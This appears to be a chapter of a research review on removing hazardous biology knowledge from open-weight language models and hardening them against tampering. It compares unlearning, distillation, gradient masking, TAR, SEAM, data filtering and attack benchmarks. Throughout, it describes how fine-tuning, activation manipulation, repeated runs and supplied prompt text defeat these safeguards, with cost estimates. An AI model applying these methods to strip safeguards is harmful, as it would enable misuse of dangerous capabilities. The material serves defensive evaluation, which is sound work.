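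Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers, mostly on Llama 3 8B. They allowed each method to reduce accuracy by at most 5% on the subjects the model should keep. For knowledge from pretraining, including a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, accuracy after retraining was at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. This ratio is somewhat higher than *r*. If a model fell from 70% to 25% and came back to 61.6%, the ratio would be 88%, but *r* would be 81%, and even a model that recovered nothing would have a ratio of 36%. By either measure, most of the knowledge had survived. Even when they made RMU so strong that the model scored only 25% on the subjects it was meant to keep, retraining still recovered most of the dates.

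The result was different for facts the model learned during fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays, fine-tuned the model on those birthdays, and then had it unlearn them. When the unlearning method was gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining gave a ratio below 35%, but the ratio was still high after RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, which are easy to reverse, much as Jain and colleagues found in their toy models. Many unlearning studies use invented facts so that researchers can be sure what the model knew. These studies may make a method look more thorough than it would be on chemistry or virology learned in pretraining.

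Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, then attacked each resulting model in eleven ways. Five attacks searched for prompts, and six altered the weights or activations. The table shows five of the methods. Fluency is a conversation score from 0 to 1, and the last column is *r* for the best tampering attack.

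| Method | WMDP biology after unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Fluency | Lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 | – |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 | 93% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 | 70% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 | 91% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 | 102% |
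| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 | 19% |

The other three methods lost between 84% and 88% of their effect. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. Some of these attacks used biology papers from the forget set, so a little of the recovery may be new learning, but 128 examples are probably too few to account for much of it.

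How well circuit breaking works depends heavily on what the attacker can do. Of the eight methods, it was the best at removing the knowledge while keeping the model useful, and the best prompt attack added only two points. But it failed almost completely against an attacker who could change the weights. Only TAR, a method built specifically to resist tampering, withstood that kind of attack, and it left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

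These three studies agree on the main point despite using different attacks and standards of proof. Their weakness is that nearly all the evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion weights and from multiple-choice questions about facts. Deeb and Roger's method cannot easily test whether a model has lost a skill, such as writing code, because a skill does not divide into independent pieces.

### Training a fresh student

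Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found evidence that unlearning has a more basic problem than crude methods, because a model can behave as if it lacks a capability and still retain it. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a second on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model in both languages until their outputs were nearly identical. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean perfectly. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual one learned the language much faster. They got the same result in an experiment with arithmetic, where the models were supposed to forget multiplication and division but not addition and subtraction.

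The researchers then trained a model with random weights to imitate the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. In this kind of training, called distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the probabilities that an existing model (the teacher) gives to each possible next token. Knowledge of Korean that remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't affect its outputs therefore cannot pass to the student.

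Developers of real models have no perfectly ignorant teacher for a student to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. The students relearned the forbidden subject much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. How well a student resisted relearning depended on the quality of its teacher. In arithmetic, the teacher unlearned with RMU got only 62% of additions and subtractions right, and it still got 6.8% of multiplications and divisions right. A teacher trained to be maximally unsure about the forget set scored 80% and 1.3%, and its student was more resistant.

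Training a student from nothing is expensive, and a developer may prefer to damage the unlearned model and then repair it. Lee and colleagues set the student's starting weights to

*θ*(student) = (1 − *α*) *θ*(unlearned) + *αβN*,

where *N* is random noise, *β* scales the noise and *α*, unrelated to the *α* in RMU, runs from 0 to 1. At *α* = 0 the student is just the unlearned model, and when *α* and *β* are both 1 it is a blank one. More damage means more resistance to relearning and a longer repair. At the strongest setting the result matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing power. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining text as forbidden or allowed, whereas a developer who filters has to classify all of it.

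Those figures are for Korean and arithmetic. On WMDP, with Google's Gemma 2 2B, the method slowed relearning but lowered MMLU performance by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used text amounting to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. That is plausible, but only a far larger run would settle it. Developers who already intend to distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one, as many do, could unlearn the teacher first at little extra expense. Others would have to pay for something close to a second pretraining run.

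### Keeping a subject in weights that can be deleted

Unlearning is hard partly because a model's knowledge of a subject is spread over weights the model also uses for other things. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes how a developer can try to keep that knowledge in one place from the start. For each piece of training text, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the size and direction of each weight's adjustment. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask, usually of ones and zeros, so that text on a chosen subject changes only a chosen region of the model. After training, the developer deletes that region.

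*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant called selective gradient masking. The developer reserves a small part of each layer for the forbidden subject. When the model trains on text labelled as forbidden, it uses all its weights to make predictions, but only the reserved weights change. On clearly harmless text, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to predict text without them. Text that the developer could not classify trains the whole model normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

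This approach could handle unclassified text better than data filtering does. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the document stays in the training data and the model learns from it. With gradient masking, a missed document still mostly changes the reserved weights, because they already specialise in its subject, so deleting those weights removes most of what the model learned from it. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. When they deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled, filtering soon stopped working, while masking got worse only gradually. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights in larger models, but the largest model in this test had only 64 million weights.

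They also trained models with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the narrow filter) and another that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science (the strict filter). Gradient masking removed more biology than either filter for the same level of general ability, but made training about 6% less efficient. They then fine-tuned each model on biology and counted the tokens it needed to match a model with nothing removed at predicting biology text. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens, the narrow-filter model 85 million, and the strict-filter and gradient-masking models 92 million each.

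Matching a strict filter's resistance while losing less is about as good a result as anyone could expect from erasure. But Kimi K3 has about 11,000 times as many weights as these models, and Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predict encyclopedia text, not how well they help with a laboratory procedure. The developer must also decide before pretraining which subject to remove, and gradient masking cannot be applied to a model that already exists.

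### Results from 2026

Researchers have continued to look for a method that takes little compute and works on finished models, and the newest ones do better on the standard tests. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reported lower WMDP accuracy than RMU in both biology and computer security on two models, with slightly higher MMLU scores. Since RMU had already brought accuracy close to the level of guessing, these gains matter less than what happens after retraining.

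*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) concludes that current unlearning methods still fail. Unlearning has to make a model's activations for forbidden text different from those for permitted text. According to the paper, existing methods do this mainly along the few directions in which activations vary most, and retraining easily reverses changes there. The paper's own method also separates the two sets of activations along minor directions, where changes mostly survive retraining. After retraining, models unlearned this way have markedly lower accuracy on WMDP's computer-security questions.

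The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes another approach, motivated by the observation that a tiny change to a model's weights can often undo unlearning. Methods of this type simulate the attacker during unlearning. At each step, the algorithm finds the small weight change that would bring back the most knowledge, then trains the model so that even this change would not restore it. This helps against small attacks, but in the Korean and arithmetic experiments of Lee and colleagues, one such method weakened considerably as retraining continued, while the distilled models held up.

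Selective gradient masking has the best published result for resisting relearning. Distillation resists it best among the methods that can be applied after pretraining. Neither has yet shown a clear advantage on hazardous knowledge in a model large enough to be a concern. If a developer is about to release the weights of a finished model and cannot afford to retrain it, the available methods only make the knowledge harder to reach.

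## Can a model be built to resist tampering?

Developers can make a safeguard harder to remove, but the method that did best in independent tests also badly damaged the model. Most methods that did little damage left the model almost as easy to misuse after a determined attack as one with no added protection. Much recent work therefore focuses on how to measure resistance properly and what developers can honestly claim.

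### Training against a simulated attacker

Ordinary refusal training rewards a model for refusing with its current weights, so it does little to determine how the model will behave after someone changes them. In tamper-resistance training, the developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model and adjusts the original so that the same attack will work less well next time.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to Llama 3 8B in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, calling their method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They assume an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them for hundreds of steps, but who cannot use a large fraction of the computing power that pretraining took. Anyone with that much could train a model without safeguards instead. They also note that a developer could get perfect resistance by overwriting the weights with random noise,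 so a test of resistance means little unless it also measures what the model can still do.

TAR begins with a form of unlearning similar to RMU, which lowers the model's score but is easy to reverse. To remove knowledge of biology, it then repeats the following round 750 times:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. At several points during the attack, measure how confidently the copy predicts biology text that the attack did not use.
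3. Calculate which change to the weights would have left the attacked copy less confident.
4. Apply that change to the original weights, along with a second change that preserves ordinary ability, and discard the copy.

The repeated updates to the original weights are the outer loop. In symbols, TAR looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

*λ*₁ × [average over attacks *A* of *R*(*A*(*θ*))] + *λ*₂ × *K*(*θ*).

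Here *A*(*θ*) stands for the weights after attack *A*. *R* is high if the attacked model still predicts biology text confidently, and *K* is high if the model, before any attack, has lost ordinary ability. In words, the model should lack the forbidden knowledge even after an attack and should otherwise be as good as it was.

For *R*, Tamirisa and colleagues use

*R* = Σ *p*(*t*) log *p*(*t*),

where *p*(*t*) is the probability that the attacked model gives to token *t* as the next one. This is the negative of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Its lowest possible value is about −11.8, which it reaches when the model considers all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary equally likely. An earlier method had simply maximised the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried that, the error shot up in the first few steps of each simulated attack and was low again afterwards. With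 entropy, the simulated attacks eventually failed along their whole length.

*K* is the usual prediction error on harmless text plus a retain term like RMU's, which is measured against a copy of the model saved before the rounds began. *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between the two aims. With both at 1, the model scored 62.5% on subjects it was supposed to keep, and attacks raised its biology score to 39.9% on average. Raising *λ*₁ to 4 lowered the average biology score after attacks to 35.2%, but it also lowered the score on the subjects to be kept to 54.7%.

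Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights affects the weights 64 steps later would take far too much memory and time. TAR instead treats each attack as a fixed shift added to *θ*, and applies the correction measured at the shifted weights directly to the starting weights. Even with this shortcut, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated 48,000 attack steps (750 rounds of 64) on eight high-end graphics processors. Their test attacks usually lasted 500 steps, so the defender did about a hundred times as much training as a typical attacker, on a fairly small model. Tamirisa and colleagues list the computation needed for larger models as an unsolved problem.

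The table gives accuracy in per cent on the WMDP questions and, in the last column, on MMLU subjects unrelated to the one removed. The figures after attack are averages over 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects.

| Subject | Original model | After TAR | After TAR and attack | After RMU and attack | Other subjects, before and after TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
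| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

These average results are much better than any earlier method's, but TAR still failed completely against some attacks. Two of the 26 biology attacks used a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and they brought the score back to 68% and 62%. TAR's training simulations had not included that kind of attack. Another type, which mixes harmless and forbidden text, broke an early version of the method, raising the average score to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added it to the simulations, the figure fell to 29.7%. They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one by one. It also suggests that TAR protects best against attacks its developers anticipated.

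The method was less effective at preserving refusals. After both models were fine-tuned on harmful examples, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with the TAR model and 72.5% with the ordinary Llama model. Before any tampering, the TAR model was easier to trick, with a success rate of 31.4% against 14.7%.

### What happened when others tested it

TAR was first released with a stronger claim, that it could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the released models and, at first, the original code. They ran three of the original 1,000-step attacks five times each, changing only the random order of the training examples. Some of the attacks failed, as Tamirisa and colleagues had reported, but the best run of each raised biology accuracy above 60%,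 close to the unprotected model's score.

An attacker needs only one success. If a single run works with probability *p*, at least one of *n* independent runs works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.2 and ten runs, that is about 89%. A defence that stops four attacks out of five would look strong in a table of averages, but would probably fail against someone willing to spend a weekend making repeated attempts.

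Attacks also became more reliable when Qi, Wei and colleagues replaced the original training program with a standard one or slightly changed the settings. The usual test, which reads off the most probable letter, understated the first released model's knowledge. The model scored near 25% on that test, but above 45% when the testers put the questions in its normal chat format and read its full answers. A corrected version fixed this flaw but was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. Fine-tuning that version on text from the retain set, which should contain nothing forbidden, also restored most of its biology score. The knowledge was evidently still there, as it was after the unlearning methods that Łucki and colleagues tested.

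Qi, Wei and colleagues also investigated why TAR stops some attacks. In the first few steps of fine-tuning, the weight updates become enormous, and the researchers suspect that this ruins the model before it can relearn anything. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the early updates small. If that explanation is right, TAR works mainly by making careless fine-tuning fail, and offers less protection against people who know how to stabilise a training run.

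Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to two mistakes. The training data they had meant to be harmless contained a lot of forbidden material, and a software fault made the test attacks repeat data orderings already used in training. After correcting both, they confirmed that results at 1,000 steps vary with the order of the data, but found that resistance held for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks. The published paper therefore claims resistance to hundreds of steps, which the 1,000-step attacks do not directly contradict.

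Very short attacks mostly fail. Che and colleagues tried nine short fine-tuning attacks on a TAR model, and only one raised its biology score by more than ten points. But they called this robustness "unremarkable" given the damage TAR had already done.

Qi, Wei and colleagues found the same problem with RepNoise as with TAR. RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal signals for harmful material into noise. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. But in repeated runs at two of the three learning rates the developers had used, the worst result was almost the same as for an unprotected model. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also largely restored the harmful answers.

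### Models that break when someone alters them

When TAR does resist an attack, the attacked model usually does badly on other subjects too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable, since keeping the model useful after tampering is the attacker's problem. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues introduced the term "self-destructing model" for one that is hard to adapt to a harmful task but remains good at its intended one. They hoped to increase the computing power, data and talent that misuse requires, as a supplement to licences and access controls. Later researchers made damage to the model the main aim, building versions that lose general ability when somebody trains them on harmful material.

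Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, describe a method of this kind called SEAM. Let *g*ₐ be the gradient of the model's error on harmful examples and *g*ᵦ the gradient of its error on harmless ones. An attacker who takes a small step of size *η* against *g*ₐ, to reduce the error on harmful examples, changes the error on harmless ones by approximately

−*η* (*g*ₐ · *g*ᵦ).

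Training lowers both errors if the two gradients point in similar directions, but if they point in opposite directions, every step towards harmful ability makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM therefore trains the model to minimise the cosine between the gradients. A second term makes harmful answers less probable at the outset, so the attacker needs more training to reach them and damages the model more in the process. A third term trains the model on refusals, which also turned out to stabilise its general ability.

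In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with SEAM on seven categories of harmful content and then attacked it with examples from seven others. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Harmfulness is the average rating from an automated classifier, and general ability is the average score on four standard tests. Both are percentages.

| Learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness, ordinary model | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, ordinary model | General ability, SEAM |
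|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 3.8 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
| 0.00002 | 27.1 | 11.7 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| 0.00005 | 78.5 | 1.5 | 50.2 | 47.7 |
| 0.00008 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 49.1 | 37.3 |
| 0.0001 | 79.6 | 0.0 | 48.8 | 33.7 |
| 0.0002 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 26.6 |

The stronger attacks ruined the protected model, while the ordinary model became harmful and stayed capable. Before the attack, SEAM had reduced general ability by less than one point, far less than TAR did. The gentlest attack narrowly succeeded by Wang and colleagues' standard, under which a model is compromised if harmfulness exceeds 10% while general ability stays above 30%.

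Innocent users could also trigger a trap of this kind. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that people who fine-tune a TAR model must keep forbidden material out of their data, or they may ruin the model by accident. SEAM seems to tolerate such material better. When a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the model kept its general ability and its harmfulness reached only 9.5%, against 76.6% for the ordinary model. Fine-tuning it on sensitive but harmless questions did no damage either.

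An attacker whose copy of the model self-destructs still has the original download. The failed run uses some computing time, but the attacker can try again with other settings. Wang and colleagues tested SEAM against several attacks designed around it, but they leave to future work attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while deliberately preserving the model's abilities. They also have not tested SEAM on very large models. Outsiders broke TAR and RepNoise by varying the conditions, and SEAM needs similar outside testing before a developer relies on its results.

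### Measuring resistance

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose their own attacks, models and measures, which makes the results hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues released TamperBench in February 2026 to run the same tests on different defences. In the main experiment, at least one of the nine attacks succeeded against each of the 21 models. The most severe attack was typically fine-tuning on harmful requests combined with wording meant to trick the model, which produced an average harmfulness score of 0.84 out of 1. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples produced an average of 0.82. Altering a model's internal signals while it runs had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The unprotected Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after the malicious attacks.

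Of the five hardened versions of Llama 3 8B in that experiment, the TAR model did best. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 below the unprotected model's 0.88. But even before any attack, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, the test of general ability, while the unprotected model scored 45%. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A method called CRL kept the model's general ability but did not change its average harmfulness under malicious attacks.

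Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to each of three models. Four of the seven, including a self-degrading defence called SDD, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the unprotected level on the two post-trained models. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The remaining two defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, and the attacks still made those models harmful.

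The defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. A defence like this might help a hospital that accidentally weakens a model's refusals. It would not stop someone trying to remove them, since harmfulness under the full attack was at least 0.82 with every setting.

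TamperBench picks out the most harmful result an attacker can get without losing much ability. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, follow a model throughout the attack instead, because a safeguard that lasts 400 steps is better than one that lasts 50, even if both end up equally broken. Every 100 steps they measure safety *S*, which is 1 minus the accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, and capability *C*, the average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two and take the area under the resulting curve. The published scores run from 0 to 1, which implies dividing that area by the number of steps, *T*:

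score = (1/*T*) × ∫ *S*(*t*) × *C*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *t* = *T*.

Take three invented models and an attack of 300 steps. Each cell shows safety times capability.

| Step | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 |
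| 300 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 |

The area over each interval is roughly the average of the products at its two ends, multiplied by its length. For P, the total is 100 × (0.42 + 0.39 + 0.30) = 111, and dividing by 300 steps gives a score of 0.37. For Q, the total is 100 × (0.33 + 0.24 + 0.24) = 81, which gives a score of 0.27. P and Q would get the same result on a test that measured only the start and the end. R never reveals anything, but it scores only 0.15 because it is nearly useless.

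The real TAR model resembles R. It came last of eleven models, with a score of 0.145. The top two were Phi-3 Mini (0.358) and Qwen3 1.7B (0.334), neither of which had special protection. TAR's average safety was 0.917, meaning it answered about 8% of biology questions correctly. Guessing would get 25%, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers.

The ranking is less informative about the other models. Biology knowledge had never been removed from most of them, so the attack had little to restore, and a high score may reflect good general ability. The best of the three hardened Llama models scored 0.321, and an unprotected Llama scored 0.316. Each accuracy figure comes from only 100 questions, and changing one setting of the attack moved a model's score by 0.022, so the 0.005 gap between the two Llama models is not evidence that the defence worked.

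### What a developer can claim

Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that developers learn from the makers of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. A comparable claim for a model would name the permitted kinds of alteration, the attacker's data and computing power, and the worst result over many attempts. For example, a developer might state that in the worst of five runs of each attack, none longer than 500 steps, biology accuracy stayed below 40%. Even that claim would not hold for TAR unless it excluded the fine-tuning that broke it, which took little computing power. The kind of alteration matters because, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reported in 2026, defences against retraining may fail against alterations that need no training and less computing power.

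The comparison with safes overstates the value of delay for models. Fifteen minutes is useful if an alarm has gone off and the police are on their way. Nobody interrupts a person fine-tuning a downloaded model at home, so the delay itself matters little compared with the money, data and skill the attack takes.

An attack of 500 steps takes little computing power. With 64 examples per step and 256 tokens per example, it processes about 8 million tokens. The usual rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. One of the processors that Tamirisa and colleagues used could do this in roughly an hour, and renting one for that long costs a few dollars. Finding suitable training text and the right settings may well cost more, but only the first successful attacker has to pay for that, since everyone else can download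 the result.

A developer should also say who did the testing. Casper and colleagues, whom Hossain and colleagues cite, observe that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have found resistance to several hundred at best. O'Brien and colleagues also tested their own filtered models, for which they report resistance to 10,000 steps, although those models have no hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover.

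## What happens when dangerous text is left out of training?

A model trained without documents on a dangerous subject learns little about it, and teaching it the subject later takes far more text than removing a refusal or reversing unlearning. But filtering does not stop the model from using a document in its prompt. Two AI companies that tried filtering found smaller effects than the main public study did, or none. It is also uncertain how well filtering would work on a large model that reasons well.

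### One thousand documents

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford designed *Deep Ignorance* to isolate the effect of the training text. They trained a series of models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens per model. The models had the same design and settings, so differences in what they learned almost certainly came from the documents. The pretraining text was about 410 million English web documents. Half of the annealing text was also web pages, and the rest was mostly instructions, academic papers and encyclopedia articles.

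The filter has two stages, the first of which is a word list. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget set (the research papers behind its questions) and pick out scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. They then dropped terms too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. Many are names of viruses or laboratory materials, but the list also includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", which often appear in harmless medical writing. The filter therefore flags only documents that contain at least two of the terms.

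The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that estimates the probability that a text deals with the forbidden subject. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. The expert-labelled ones were nearly all scientific papers, so the researchers had another model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles, since the same knowledge might appear in those forms on the web. The classifier reads a long document in pieces and rejects it if any piece scores above 0.0105, a probability of about 1%.

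Of every 1,000 annealing documents, about 906 contain fewer than two terms from the word list and go straight into the training data. The other 94 go to the classifier, which rejects about 50 and accepts about 44. The word list flags 8.42% of pretraining documents, and for their two main filtered models, the researchers discarded all of these without using the classifier. A much more lenient version used both stages and rejected a document only if the classifier put the probability above 50%, which removed about 0.9% of documents.

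Most of the 84 were probably harmless. In a test on labelled documents, the word list caught 98% of the forbidden ones, but only 44% of what it caught was forbidden. More than a third of the documents in that test were forbidden, a far higher share than on the web, so in real training data the forbidden share of what the list catches must be even lower. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward catching too much, because they worried more about missing forbidden documents than about losing harmless ones.

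Applying both stages to all the training text added 0.83% to the arithmetic needed to train a model, not counting the word search, which runs on ordinary processors. About two thirds of the added arithmetic went into preparing examples for the classifier, which a developer has to do only once. The increase looks larger when measured in machine time. Filtering occupied 80 graphics processors for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. However, a developer can use the same filtered text for many models.

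### What the filtered models knew

The table gives percentage scores for the unfiltered model and three filtered ones. The two WMDP columns use the formats described earlier. One is multiple choice without the easily guessed questions, and the other scores each answer separately. Guessing scores 25% on both.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
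|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

With the answers scored separately, the filtered models do about as well as a guesser. In multiple choice they do somewhat better. If the score above 25% measures knowledge, the best filter removed half of it:

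(43.0 − 34.0) / (43.0 − 25) = 50%.

Some of the score that remains after filtering may reflect skill at taking tests rather than knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues used three models to find the easily guessed questions. These models picked the right answer 50% to 55% of the time when shown only the answer choices, and all three got the same 405 questions right, nearly a third of the total. The model in the third row scored 57% on those questions despite the filtering, compared with 34% on the rest. Its score on the whole set was 41%, which would have suggested that it kept much more knowledge of the subject.

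The filtered models might also have scored low because their training data had too few multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the word list flagged. Both improved by about two points and the gap between them remained, so the filtered model's lower score reflected missing knowledge.

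Filtering hardly reduced the models' general ability. The average score rose in two of the filtered models, but mainly because of one test, which asks for the last word of a passage, so the rise is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that discarding so much harmless text did so little damage, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than about filtering too much.

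One weakness of the study is that even the unfiltered model had learned little biology. The researchers had a limited budget and stopped training once the model scored just over 50% on the ordinary WMDP questions. It scored 43% on the harder set, where Llama 3.1 8B scores 65%. The filter therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a commercial model of the same size.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

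O'Brien and colleagues call a filtered model tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered model after an attack. In their main attack, they fine-tuned the filtered model on the biology forget set, a collection of papers closely related to the test material. They went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. They ran the attack four times, twice changing all the weights and twice training only a small set of added weights.

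The filtered models learned some of the subject, but their scores stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's to the end. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal signals on harmful text, to an unfiltered model, but a little retraining returned its score to the original level. Circuit breaking also failed when they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text instead, while the filtered models' scores did not change. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own letters is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

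One exception was an attack that manipulated the models' internal signals without retraining them. It was surprisingly effective against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but it did not work when the researchers scored the answers separately. They suspect that it gave the models a better way of guessing.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much training. The attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or roughly a hundred dollars at a few dollars per processor-hour. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of what the developer used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect finding good text to be harder. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than a harmless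 stand-in.

That figure may overstate the obstacle. It includes the cost of writing the test questions, which an attacker does not need, and the forget set consists of papers from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. A filter can also help an attacker, who could use its word list to find documents to train on. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code but withheld the documents it removed.

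### When the text is in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned in training if the fact is in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. In the closed-book version, the models saw only the question. In the open-book version, they also saw the abstract containing the answer.

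The filtered models did little better than guessing on the closed-book test, but nearly matched the unfiltered model on the open-book test, where they were given relevant abstracts. They had learned to read scientific prose from their general training, and filtering did not remove that ability. An AI agent with web search could find such abstracts itself, although a real search may not always return the right document, as the open-book test does.

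Circuit breaking covers part of this gap. Filtered models trained with it mostly failed the open-book questions too, because the method disrupts the processing of text on the subject wherever the text comes from. Combining filtering with circuit breaking also worked better than either method alone against prompts containing worked examples and against direct manipulation of the models' internal signals.

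However, no tested defence survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. Fine-tuning easily removes circuit breaking, and the supplied text then provides the information that filtering kept out. Anyone with the weights can use both methods, and the two defences compensate for each other's weaknesses only against an attacker who uses one.

The researchers also tried teaching a filtered model falsehoods. They had Claude rewrite the forget-set papers with wrong facts, plausible in one version and nearly nonsensical in another, and added the fake papers to the model's annealing text. The resulting models learned the real subject slightly more slowly in one type of test, but several other scores went up. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. They found no convincing advantage over filtering alone.

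Filtering also seems to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge, but not from behaving badly. Other researchers had trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on text from which they had removed toxic and otherwise harmful material. O'Brien and colleagues found that it was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than an unfiltered counterpart, and considerably easier to manipulate with a series of examples in the prompt. Their hypothesis, which fits the results, is that a model can be abusive without any specific knowledge, whereas a laboratory procedure consists of precise facts found in relatively few documents.

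### Results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month, August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one without documents that a classifier had flagged as relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 33%, by the same calculation as above:

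(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%.

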